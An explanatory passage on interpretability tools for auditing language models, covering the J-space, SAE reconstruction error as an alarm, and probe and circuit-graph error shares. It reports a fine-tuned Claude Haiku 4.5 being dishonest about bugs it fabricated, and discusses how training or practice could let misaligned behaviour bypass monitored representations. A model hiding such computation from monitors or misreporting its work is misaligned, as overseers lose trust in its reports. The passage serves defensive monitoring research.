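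The same study gives direct evidence that training can change which representations a model uses. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. In tests where nobody asked for reflections, the model became more honest about bugs it had fabricated, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in its J-space, and removing 176 of these directions raised the score to 0.22. Training made the relevant computation easier to read in this case, so it seems possible that training could also make it harder to read.

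Practice might have that effect without any pressure to hide. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, because it had practised continuing text so much that this skill no longer depended on the J-space. The researchers warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. They have not observed such a case, and an SAE could still detect a behaviour outside the J-space.

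### Monitoring the error

Auditors can also learn from the residue, most simply by measuring its size. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses an SAE to improve an image classifier by strengthening selected latents, which helps only when the SAE reconstructs the image's activations well. The method therefore measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on each image, which requires no labels, and uses the unmodified classifier when the FVU is too high. This check blocked the change on more images where strengthening latents would have lowered accuracy, bringing accuracy back towards its original level, and it preserved most of the gains where reconstruction was good.

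A similar alarm for language models would flag text on which the dictionary fits unusually badly, possibly including the spelled-out request. It would need careful calibration, because if 1% of ordinary tokens exceed the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens will trigger it about ten times. Engels and colleagues could largely predict the size of the error from the activation, so a better alarm would respond only to error beyond that prediction. Even then, an alert would show that the latents are an unreliable guide to the text, not that the model is doing anything harmful.

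A probe's score is a sum, so the average difference in score between harmful and harmless prompts splits exactly into a part from the latents and a part from the error, $w \cdot e$. If the error contributes 3 points of a 10-point difference, it accounts for 30% of the separation. This share depends on the probe, since another probe with the same accuracy could divide its weight differently between the latents and the error. Training a second probe on $e$ alone would show whether the error is enough to identify harmful prompts.

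With every circuit graph explanation, an auditor could report the share of influence that begins in error nodes, both for the whole graph and for each step. In the "B O M B" graph, the steps from the harmful-request latents to the refusal were easy to follow, but the errors were concentrated just before them. A single average for the whole graph could have hidden that the missing part was the cause.
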